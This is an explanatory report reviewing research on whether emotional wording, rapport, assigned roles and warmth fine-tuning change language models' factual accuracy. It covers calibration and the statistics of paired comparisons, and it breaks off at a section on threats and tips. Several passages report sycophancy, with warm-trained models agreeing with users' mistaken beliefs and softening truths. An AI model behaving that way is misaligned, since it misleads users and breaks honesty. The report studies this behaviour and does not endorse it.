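# Do emotional wording, rapport and assigned roles change the factual accuracy of language models?

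## What is varied and what is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write replies to typed messages. People write to them in ordinary language, and may say please, mention that a job depends on the answer, treat the model as a friend, threaten it, or open with "You are a physics expert". Many believe that this improves the answers. Researchers test this by asking a model questions with known answers, once plainly and once with the extra wording, and counting the right answers each time.

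Framing is wording around a question that changes its tone or social setting without changing the question itself. The capital of Australia is Canberra whether the person asking is cheerful or desperate, so framing can affect accuracy only by affecting the model. Models learn from human writing, where tone and content go together, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, reason that emotional wording may therefore shift a model's behaviour. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, start from the observation that people soften difficult truths and tell white lies to keep a relationship smooth. A model that has learned to write like a friend may have picked up that habit too.

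Many of the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which newer models have since overtaken. The results may not apply to these newer models.

### Four things that vary

Experiments change the user's tone, the role the prompt assigns to the model, the tone of the model's replies, or the belief the user states. Popular advice tends to group these together as "being nice to the AI". The table shows one question rewritten in each way.

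| What changes | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | What is the capital of Australia? |
| User's tone: stakes | This is important to my career. What is the capital of Australia? |
| User's tone: sadness | I have had a terrible week. What is the capital of Australia? |
| User's tone: command | I order you to answer. What is the capital of Australia? |
| User's tone: friendship | I always enjoy talking with you. What is the capital of Australia? |
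| Role | You are a geography expert. What is the capital of Australia? |
| Model's tone, by prompt | Standing instructions to reply like a caring friend, then the plain question |
| Model's tone, by training | The plain question, put to a model with further training on warm replies |
| User's belief | What is the capital of Australia? I think the answer is Sydney. |

An emotional prompt adds a feeling, an appeal, a threat or a statement of stakes to the question. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, uses the career sentence as its example. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write one-sentence expressions of six emotions, including happiness and disgust, and placed each sentence before the question. They instructed GPT-4o not to change the question's numbers, names, scope or difficulty. Rapport, a friendly relationship that user and model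 build over one or more conversations, is harder to reproduce. Many tests use a single sentence of affection instead, which may miss any effects of a long exchange.

A role prompt, or persona prompt, tells the model who to be. It can appear in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. A role need not involve emotion, and an expert role is a claim about the model's knowledge more than its manner.

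Warmth is the degree to which a model's replies sound friendly, caring and well-meaning. It can come from a system prompt or from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. They distinguish warmth from role-play because the model keeps its general identity as an assistant and only its manner changes. In practice the two can overlap. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used a system prompt to request replies "as if you were their closest and most supportive friend", which assigns both a tone and something close to a role.

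A stated belief, such as "I think the answer is Sydney", differs from tone, such as "I have had a terrible week", because it gives the model an answer to agree with. Some wordings combine the two. For example, one of the high-stakes sentences in the same 2025 study, "I've publicly advocated for this position", also hints at the user's belief without saying what it is.

To separate these factors, Ibrahim and colleagues crossed them, asking each question in nine settings (plain, three emotions, three kinds of relationship to the model, high and low stakes), each with and without a stated belief, for eighteen conditions in all. Every such test needs a control condition, which is the same test without the factor under study. The bare question can serve as a control, but an added sentence also makes the message longer and more conversational, which might itself change the answer. The 2025 study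 therefore also used a neutral filler, a remark about having discussed the subject with friends the day before.

The right control for a warm model is less obvious. Comparing it with the original model doesn't separate the effect of the warm style from the effect of further training. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added as a control a copy of each model fine-tuned on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues instead fine-tuned some models on the same conversations as their warm models, but in a cold, terse style. Much of the disagreement over warm models is about which of these comparisons is right.

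### Accuracy, calibration and sycophancy

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the remainder. This report gives differences in percentage points. The unit affects how large a change looks. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% is three points, but it is also a 60% increase in the number of errors.

Answers that are a letter or a number are easy to mark, but for free-text answers researchers often use another model as the judge. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o marked a reply correct if any part of it matched the right answer, and incorrect if it contradicted that answer or matched the wrong one. Two of the researchers checked 235 replies by hand. Their marks matched each other on 95.7% of the replies, and GPT-4o's matched one researcher's on 90.2% and the other's on 86.0%. That level of agreement is good enough for measuring large differences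 but less reliable for differences of a point or two, especially if a chatty style makes replies harder to mark. Researchers also have to decide how to count refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues left them out of most of their counts. On medical questions the original Llama-70B refused 633 times and its warm version 50 times, so the two versions were not always marked on the same questions.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers can infer confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or from how often it repeats an answer, but users mostly see stated confidence, which the model gives in words or as a number. Researchers can ask for it in several ways. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*,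 asked Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a confidence figure with each answer, and in another version asked beforehand how many of ten questions the model could get right.

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made it the main measure in its tests, crediting it to work from 2015. The method sorts answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and computes

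ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where N is the number of answers, n(b) the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are right, and conf(b) their average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, and ten more at 60% confidence and six are right. The gap in the 90% bin is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3 and the gap in the 60% bin is zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

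The bins matter because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an overall average. If nine of the ten answers at 60% had been right instead of six, the model's overall accuracy and average confidence would both have been 75%, but its ECE would have been 0.30. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes, however, that the original definition of ECE left the binning ambiguous. ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. When a bin holds few answers, chance alone produces a gap. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 60% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 60% by 12 percentage points on average. A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide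 which answers to doubt.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user where the evidence does not warrant it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic when three conditions hold: the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a view of themselves; the reply shifts toward that cue; and the shift makes the reply less honest or less careful with evidence, for instance by leaving out a correction. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not qualify by themselves, so agreeing with a user who says Canberra is the capital of Australia is not sycophantic.

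Because of the second condition, a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion is weak evidence of sycophancy on its own. A model that also answers "Sydney" to the plain question does not know the answer. Researchers therefore commonly ask the question with and without the false belief and measure sycophancy as the rise in the error rate. This method detects only overt sycophancy. Li and colleagues argue that praise, selective emphasis or silence about a bad premise can mislead even when the reply contains no false statement, and an answer key will not detect that.

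### Why the questions must be the same

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares a student who scored 50% on this year's exam with one who scored 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may have been easier, so the ten-point difference would mean more if both students had taken the same exam. Similarly, when a model answers the same questions with and without a framing, a difference in accuracy can't come from one set of questions being harder. Statisticians call this a paired comparison.

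The arithmetic is short. Score each question +1 if the framing turned a wrong answer right, −1 if it turned a right answer wrong, and 0 if nothing changed. With b gains and c losses among n questions, the change in accuracy is

(b − c)/n

This is an estimate from a limited sample, and its standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the value that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

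√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For answers marked only right or wrong, this is the general paired formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), apart from a negligible difference between dividing by n and by n − 1.

If an emotional prompt changes 14 of 200 answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 6/200, or 3 points. The standard error is √(22 − 0.18)/200, or about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 7.6, so the result is consistent with a useful gain, no effect, or a small loss. If each of the 22 changed answers were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time.

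Pairing nearly halves the standard error here, which would be about 4.5 points if accuracy went from 70% to 73% on two separate sets of 200 questions. Even with pairing, the same pattern of gains and losses would need about 470 questions before the interval excluded zero. To establish "no effect", a study must therefore show that the interval is narrow enough to rule out any gain worth having, since failing to find an effect is not sufficient.

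The same model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces this noise. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini every question 100 times in each condition. However, repeats cannot replace new questions. In Miller's example, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds.

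Counting repeats or paraphrases of one question as separate questions is also a mistake. The correct analysis treats each question and its variants as one unit. Errors of this general kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Chance winners

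Testing many phrasings also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. Suppose a researcher tries twenty emotional sentences, none of which affects accuracy, and calls a result significant when chance would produce one as large only 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researcher compares all twenty with the same plain version, and the standard error is 2.3 points as in the worked example, the best of them will show a gain of about 3 points on average, which is the gain in that example.

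The same thing happens when one phrasing is tried on many models, subjects or single questions and the write-up emphasizes the best result. Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions differed by up to 60 points between "Please" and "I order", in both directions, but differed little across the whole set. Each question was repeated a hundred times, so gaps that large are unlikely to be pure noise, but they don't help predict which phrasing will do better on another question.

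Researchers who test many phrasings have two standard ways to avoid mistaking chance gains for real ones. They can require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. Or they can choose the best phrasing on one set of questions and measure it on another, where a gain that arose by chance tends to fall back to zero. Even a large reported gain deserves little trust if the researcher never retested the phrasing on new questions.

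### The question sets

Most of the experiments draw on a handful of public question sets.

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional.
- MMLU-Pro: a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten answer options instead of four.
- GPQA Diamond: the most demanding part of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions by people who hold or are working toward a doctorate.
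- TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions with short free-text answers.
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite a common misconception or falsehood.
- MedQA: questions in the style of medical licensing exams, most of them about a described patient.
- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps.

Scores on the same question set are not always comparable between studies. Shi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA as a choice between two options, so guessing scores about 50%, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also reworded MedQA so that "a 15-year-old boy" became the user's brother, which is closer to how people ask for medical advice but less like the original exam.

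### Four views

Two of the main views concern the wording that the user puts around a question, and two concern the warmth of the model's replies.

- Framing raises accuracy: Schulhoff and colleagues report, with a "may" in both cases, that emotional prompts and role prompts can improve scores on standard tests.
- Framing has no reliable effect: Zhao and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, hold that a fixed emotional sentence usually moves accuracy very little and in no consistent direction.
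- Warmth lowers accuracy: Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o and four smaller models that training a model to sound warm makes it err more often and agree more readily with users' mistakes.
- Warmth takes the blame for harm with other causes: Shi and colleagues, working with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between the conversations used for fine-tuning and the questions used for testing.

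## The case that emotional wording and roles improve answers

In 2023 and 2024, several groups of researchers reported that adding an encouraging sentence, an insult or an assigned role to a prompt made language models answer better, sometimes much better. Their reasoning is still current, but their numbers are dated because they come from GPT-3.5, early GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that time. Later sections cover repeated tests on newer models.

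The strongest version of this view is that a model can often give a better answer than it gives to a plain question. The user only has to add a sentence showing what sort of answer the situation calls for, which takes no retraining or technical skill. *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, held that combining the viewpoints of several experts, such as a clinician and a public health specialist, makes a model's answers deeper and more factually accurate.

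### The explanation from training text

The usual explanation runs as follows.

1. A model learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of human text.
2. In that text, careful answers are more common in some surroundings than in others. A physicist writing a textbook is right more often than a stranger in a comment thread, and people take more care when a job depends on the answer.
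3. The model therefore learns to continue an expert or serious opening differently from a casual one.
4. A prompt that contains such a cue makes careful text more likely, and careful text has fewer errors.

*PEMUTA* (2025), a study of automatic thesis grading, gives a version of this for roles, saying that a persona "helps activate domain-relevant knowledge".

If the explanation is right, a cue can help only when the model already has the knowledge or skill it needs. A relevant expert role should help more than an irrelevant one, a beginner's role should hurt, and a neutral sentence of the same length should have no effect. The prediction for insults is less clear, but they shouldn't help either, because in human writing "this is beyond you" seems more likely to come before a poor answer or a quarrel than before careful work.

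The studies below test whether cues change scores. None of them searched training text to see whether careful answers cluster around serious or expert wording, so the second step is an assumption. The fourth step may matter less than it once did, because developers train chat models further on examples of good replies, and a model that already answers carefully has less to gain from a cue.

### EmotionPrompt

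Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, drew on three areas of psychology to write eleven sentences to add after an instruction, a method they called EmotionPrompt. They based "This is very important to my career" and "You'd better be sure" on research on self-monitoring, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to how others will see it. They based "Take pride in your work and give it your best" on social cognitive theory, which holds that confidence in one's own ability raises effort. They based the sentences that invite another look at the answer on work on emotion regulation, which holds that people stay motivated when they see a difficulty in a more positive light.

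Some of the eleven are hardly emotional. One only asks for a confidence score between 0 and 1. Another asks for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the main reasons before adding that the task is vital to the user's career. This longer one did best on the harder of the two task collections, so some of its benefit may come from the request to explain.

The researchers tested six models: Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, BLOOM, Llama 2, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They used 45 tasks, few of which test factual knowledge. The 24 easier tasks come from Instruction Induction and include making a word plural, adding two numbers and naming the larger of two animals. The other 21, from BIG-Bench, are harder, such as working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The harder tasks are scored on a scale where 0 matches guessing and 100 matches a human expert. Each task had one instruction written by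 human experts and one written by an automatic prompt-writing program. The researchers ran the easier tasks both with and without five worked examples.

They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench. These figures come from the following scores, averaged over the six models:

| Tasks and instruction | Plain | Average of the 11 sentences | Best of the 11 sentences |
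|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Easier, machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| Easier with examples, human-written | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Easier with examples, machine-written | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
| Harder, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Harder, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

Both headline figures match the last column. The four relative gains on the easier tasks average 8%. The two on the harder tasks, 17% and 213%, average 115%. The same calculation on the middle column gives about 2% for the easier tasks and 61% for the harder ones.

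The 213% gain is large because the starting score was so low. The score more than tripled, from 2.39 to 7.47, but rose only about 5 points on a 100-point scale. On these tasks, switching to the human-written instruction, with no emotional sentence, raised the score more (to 10.16) than adding any of the eleven emotional sentences to the machine-written one.

As with the twenty emotional sentences in the earlier example, the best of eleven sentences will usually show a gain even if none of them works. If each sentence changed ten answers on a 100-question task in random directions, the best of the eleven would beat the plain version by about 5 points on average. On the easier tasks, the best sentence gained between 3.6 and 4.4 points. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this inflation if the researchers pick the best sentence separately for each task, as their description seems to indicate.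 A user has to choose a sentence before seeing the results, and the best one is hard to predict, since the career sentence did best on the easier tasks but poorly on the harder ones.

The strongest evidence for EmotionPrompt is in the middle column, which involves no such selection. With human-written instructions and worked examples, the emotional sentences added 2 points on average, and all six models improved, with GPT-4 rising from 82.1 to 84.1. Without examples, the average gain was only 0.3 points, and three of the six models did worse, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.8 to 79.0. Li and colleagues compared their sentences with the plain instruction, with "Let's think step by step" and with the machine-written instructions, but not with a neutral sentence, so the gains may come from the extra text rather than the emotion.

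To find out why the method worked, the researchers measured how strongly each word in the prompt influenced Flan-T5-Large's output. Positive words such as "confidence" and "success" had a large influence. This shows that the words affect the output, but not that they make answers more accurate. Flan-T5-Large's score on the easier tasks fell from 25.3 to 22.9, averaged across the emotional sentences. The researchers also acknowledge a conflict with psychology studies suggesting that emotional appeals do not simply raise people's reasoning ability.

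### Human ratings and truthfulness

The same team asked 106 people, most of them students, to compare the answers GPT-4 gave to 30 open-ended questions with and without an emotional prompt. Ten questions came from TruthfulQA, fifteen were meant to draw out biased answers, and five asked for creative writing or summaries. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall quality, truthfulness and social responsibility, and answers to the emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average across the three.

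This is evidence that people preferred the answers, but weaker evidence about accuracy. The truthfulness score records the raters' judgement rather than a count of correct answers, and the 10.9% figure combines that score with scores for style and responsibility. Although many people took part, they all rated the same 30 pairs of answers. The emotional prompt did worse in two cases, and in one of them its answer used more definite words, such as "completely" and "will not", where the plain answer had "generally". Li and colleagues suggest that sentences like "You'd better be sure" may lead a model to use such language.

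The team also ran all 817 TruthfulQA questions on ChatGPT, Vicuna-13b and Flan-T5-Large. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Informativeness matters because "I don't know" counts as true. The researchers reported average gains of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness. These are percentage-point gains, and they again match the results from the best sentence for each model and measure. Averaged over all eleven sentences, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5.

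ChatGPT's results support the view. Ten of the eleven sentences raised its truthfulness from 75% with the plain prompt to between 78% and 87%, and most of them also made its answers more informative. But when the prompt asked Vicuna whether that was its final answer and suggested another look, it scored 100% for truthfulness and 0% for informativeness, so it had stopped giving useful answers. The main reported gains in truthfulness and informativeness also come partly from different sentences. ChatGPT's best informativeness score, 94%, came with the request for a confidence number, which lowered its truthfulness to 61%.

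### NegativePrompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NegativePrompt*, tested ten belittling or gloomy sentences, such as "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set" and "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?" They expected the sentences to improve the models' answers, reasoning that in people, an unflattering comparison can spark competition and the discomfort of falling short can lead to more effort.

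They used the same 45 tasks and five of the same models, leaving out BLOOM, and reported relative gains of 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on BIG-Bench. These figures also match the scores for the best sentence, but the average sentence gives gains of only about 3% and 19%. With human-written instructions and no examples, the average sentence lowered the score on the easier tasks from 56.1 to 54.4. With five examples, it raised the score from 59.5 to 64.2, and all five models improved.

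Insults and encouragement produced much the same pattern, with a clear average gain when the prompt included worked examples and little or no gain on the easier tasks when it did not. The explanation from training text doesn't easily account for this, because it gives no obvious reason why "you're out of your depth" should lead to careful work. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative wording makes models more cautious. But any extra sentence between the instruction and the examples might have helped, and neither study tested a neutral one.

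Details of the set-up could also matter more than the emotional sentences. Without any emotional sentence in the prompt, Vicuna-13b scored 77% for truthfulness on the 817 TruthfulQA questions in the EmotionPrompt study and 39% in the NegativePrompt study. That gap is far larger than the average effect of the emotional sentences in either study.

### ExpertPrompting

Role prompts relate more directly to knowledge, since an expert role names the subject in which the model should do well. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed expert identity for each request and then answer as that expert. For a question about the structure of an atom, the identity was a paragraph about a physicist who specializes in atomic structure. The researchers removed phrases such as "As a physicist" from the answers to hide the role.

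Xu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to compare expert and plain answers to 500 requests. It chose the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the plain answer 23% of the time, but the study did not measure accuracy. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108. Xu and colleagues took this as a possible sign of thoroughness, but GPT-4 may have favored the length itself. A short, fixed instruction to imagine being an expert left the length almost unchanged, at 109 words, so results for the elaborate identities may not carry over to the one-line roles that most people type. When *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) measured accuracy on reasoning tests, expert prompts gave an average gain of 1%, which chance could explain (p = 0.21).

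### Role-play prompting

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong and colleagues (2023) measured GPT-3.5's accuracy on twelve sets of reasoning questions. They first told the model that it was, for example, an excellent mathematics teacher and that the user was a student. They then chose one of the model's replies in that role and placed it, with the role description, before every question.

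Accuracy improved on ten of the twelve sets and stayed about the same on the other two, where it was already above 97%. It rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems with five answer options, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task of giving the last letters of several words. The gains were only 2.7 points and 1 point on two sets of commonsense questions, which are closer to factual questions. Llama-2-70B-Chat and Vicuna-33B, tested on a few of the sets, mostly showed smaller gains.

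They then compared different roles on two sets of mathematics problems, AQuA and SVAMP.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Mathematics teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Mathematics beginner | 45.3% | 72.9% |

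The teacher role scored highest and the two weak-student roles scored lowest, as the explanation from training text predicts. But the weak-student prompts described someone who makes mistakes, so their low scores may show only that the model followed instructions. The police officer result is harder to explain, because GPT-3.5 solved only one fewer AQuA problem in that role than as a mathematician, and the same share of SVAMP problems. Most of the mathematician role's advantage over no role therefore did not come from mathematical expertise.

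Part of the gain may come from the reply the researchers placed before the question. With only a sentence telling it that it was a mathematics teacher, which is what most users would write, the model scored 57.1% on AQuA. That is nine more correct answers than with no role, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. On the last-letter task, the model scored 60.8% with the teacher role and no reply. Adding a generic, helpful reply raised this to between 69% and 76%, and the chosen reply raised it to 84.2%. Kong and colleagues attribute the last increase to deeper immersion in the role, but the chosen reply also restated the task, which may itself have helped.

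### A role or an instruction to reason?

A model often does better on a problem with several steps if it writes them out before answering, because each written step becomes part of the text it uses to work out the next. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning and often prompt it by adding "Let's think step by step". Kong and colleagues concluded that assigning a role has much the same effect indirectly. For example, a model given the role of a teacher writes out an explanation because that is what teachers do. *A Role-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for Financial Education Question Answering with LLMs* (2025) cites their work, among others, for the view that expert roles can trigger multi-step reasoning.

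The results mostly fit this account. The three largest gains came on the three tasks where GPT-3.5 did not write out its steps unprompted. On two of these, the direct instruction scored higher than the role, with 98.8% against 89.4% on tracking coin flips and 73.5% against 67.7% on tracking swapped objects. On the third, the last-letter task, the role scored 84.2% against 53.2%. The role also scored 7 to 10 points higher on AQuA and SVAMP, where the model already wrote out its steps, so getting the model to write them out can't be the whole effect. The role may have made the steps clearer or more complete.

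*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) separates the effect of a role from that of a reasoning structure, using a single puzzle about a car wash. With no system prompt, the model succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts. With an expert adviser role it still succeeded in none, although the typical reply took 7.6 seconds instead of 4.6. Adding a structure that required the model to name the task before drawing a conclusion raised the success rate to 17 out of 20. One puzzle can't settle whether roles improve answers in general.

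In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told 20 models to use their knowledge as, for example, an expert mathematician to think step by step. They compared this with the plain question and with the step-by-step instruction alone, and reported gains of up to 44 points. The comparison with the step-by-step instruction better isolates the effect of the role, because both prompts ask for reasoning. In that comparison, adding the role raised GPT-4o's score on AQuA from 71.7% to 80.3%, but made almost no difference on the school arithmetic of GSM8K (89.1% without the role and 88.5% with it). On OpenBookQA, which draws on general knowledge, GPT-4.1 rose from 87.2% to 94.4%, while GPT-4o fell from 95.6% to 95.0%.

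The 44-point gain, which matches Gemma3-12b's rise from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA, probably doesn't reflect better reasoning. AQuA questions have five options, so 23% is close to guessing, yet the same model solved 85% of the GSM8K problems. The scoring program took the first text in a reply that fitted the expected form, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it may have misread replies that gave the reasoning before the answer. On OpenBookQA, the same model scored 85.4% with the plain question, 32.8% with the step-by-step instruction and 51.4% with the role added. These large swings suggest that the wording changed the layout of the replies as well as their content.

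The choice of role also affected the results. Khan and colleagues tried eight roles on GPT-4o-mini and gave the best one to GPT-4.1, which then scored 82.7% on AQuA. When GPT-4.1 chose its own role from a description of the task, it scored 68.5%. That was about the same as with no role and well below its 80.3% on the plain question.

If roles help mainly by getting a model to reason, they should matter less for models that reason anyway. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that thinking is always on in the company's newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which think more about harder questions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that developers cannot set GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort to "none".

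### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic's advice on roles has become more modest. An earlier guide called role prompting the most powerful use of a system prompt and listed "Enhanced accuracy" as its first benefit, with legal analysis and financial modelling as examples. The current guide still recommends a role, and says even one sentence makes a difference, but it describes the benefit as focusing the model's "behavior and tone". The section on roles makes no claim about accuracy, although the guide does say that worked examples improve it. The guide also advises developers to tone down emphatic commands such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may respond by using tools too often.

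OpenAI suggests opening the standing instructions with a section on the assistant's identity, including its purpose, communication style and goals. For coding with GPT-6 Astra, it recommends defining the model's role as a software engineering agent with clear responsibilities, alongside instructions on tools and testing. In *Prompting*, OpenAI suggests putting guidance on role and tone in the system message. Its GPT-6 advice covers initiative, instruction following, writing style, delegation and testing, but does not recommend expert roles or emotional appeals for making answers more accurate.

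## Emotional appeals, threats and rewards in repeated tests

Since 2025, several teams have followed up EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt by testing emotional sentences, threats and offers of money on newer models. These additions usually raise or lower average accuracy by less than two points. Researchers still disagree about the effect on single questions, where an added sentence may change an answer from wrong to right or the reverse, and about whether anyone can predict which will happen.

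### Six emotions on six question sets

Zhao and colleagues placed sentences expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust and anger before questions from GSM8K, MedQA, OpenBookQA, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short passage), SocialIQA (questions about people's feelings and intentions in everyday situations) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The sentences were five to eight words long and often overwrought, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The models ran at temperature 0, which means they always picked the most likely next word.

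For most combinations of model, question set and emotion, accuracy stayed close to its level on the plain questions. The table gives the accuracy on the plain GSM8K problems and the change in points with each emotion. The GSM8K results also cover OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

| Model | Plain | Happiness | Surprise | Fear | Sadness | Disgust | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | +0.15 | −0.35 | +0.10 | +0.45 | +0.18 | −0.20 |
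| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | +0.23 | −1.60 | −1.34 | −0.90 | −0.35 | −1.80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.31 | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Qwen3 | 93.93% | +0.22 | −0.19 | +0.08 | +0.21 | −0.07 | −0.15 |

No emotion changed the accuracy of DeepSeek, Llama or Qwen by as much as half a percentage point, which is about seven of the roughly 1,300 test problems. Happiness raised all four models' scores, but by three problems at most. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, at least one of the six emotions would raise all four scores about 32% of the time. A score of 95% leaves little room for improvement, so harm is easier to detect than benefit on GSM8K. But accuracy on MedQA, a harder set, also stayed close to its level with plain prompts.

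Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of a GSM8K problem made little difference. Rewording the problem itself lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, perhaps because it can obscure a quantity or condition that the answer depends on.

The changes varied most on SocialIQA, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another, and no emotion was consistently best. OpenBookQA scores tended to fall slightly, and BIG-Bench Hard scores dropped for a few emotions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context matters more when the question is about people's feelings and intentions. A model might treat "I feel like crying over this mess" as part of the story it has to interpret.

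The sentences may also have carried information about the questions, because GPT-4o saw each question before writing them. In one sentence, it described a MedQA question as an "ethical dilemma", which indicates what kind of problem follows. In another, it wrote that the situation made the speaker "sick to my stomach", which could be read as a symptom when placed before a medical question.

A further test on MedQA avoided this problem by using fixed sentences at three strengths: "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", with matching versions for the other emotions. All three models stayed close to their plain scores at every strength. Scores fell slightly overall as the wording grew stronger, but some held steady or recovered.

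Zhao and colleagues also asked four graduate students to write emotional sentences for 250 MedQA questions, 219 of which had a usable answer key. Qwen3-14B was about equally accurate with the students' sentences and GPT-4o's, and neither source had a consistent advantage. A test of this size could miss a small difference. If the model were right with one version and wrong with the other on 20 of the 219 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 2 percentage points.

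### Newer models and other small changes

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of adding emotional text to prompts with the effects of typing errors, stray spaces and paraphrases. They averaged each model's accuracy over six multiple-choice sets, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA. When prompts contained no worked examples, the emotional text never raised a model's average. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.6 points, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 4.1, and six Qwen and Llama models lost between 0.01 and 2.5.

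The drop in GPT-5's score probably has little to do with emotion, since plain paraphrases of the questions also lowered its score by 4.6 to 5.7 points. Padding the prompt with five spaces at each end raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.5 points, a larger change than the emotional addition caused.

When the prompt included worked examples, the emotional addition raised the scores of all three Qwen models by 0.5 to 1.5 points and lowered those of all three Llama models by 1.2 to 3.0. EmotionPrompt's most convincing gains also came with worked examples, so the Qwen results give it some support. However, the largest Qwen model gained 1.5 points from the emotional addition and almost as much, 1.4 points, when the researchers ran some of the words together, so its gain is weak evidence that emotional wording makes a model more careful.

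### Threats and tips

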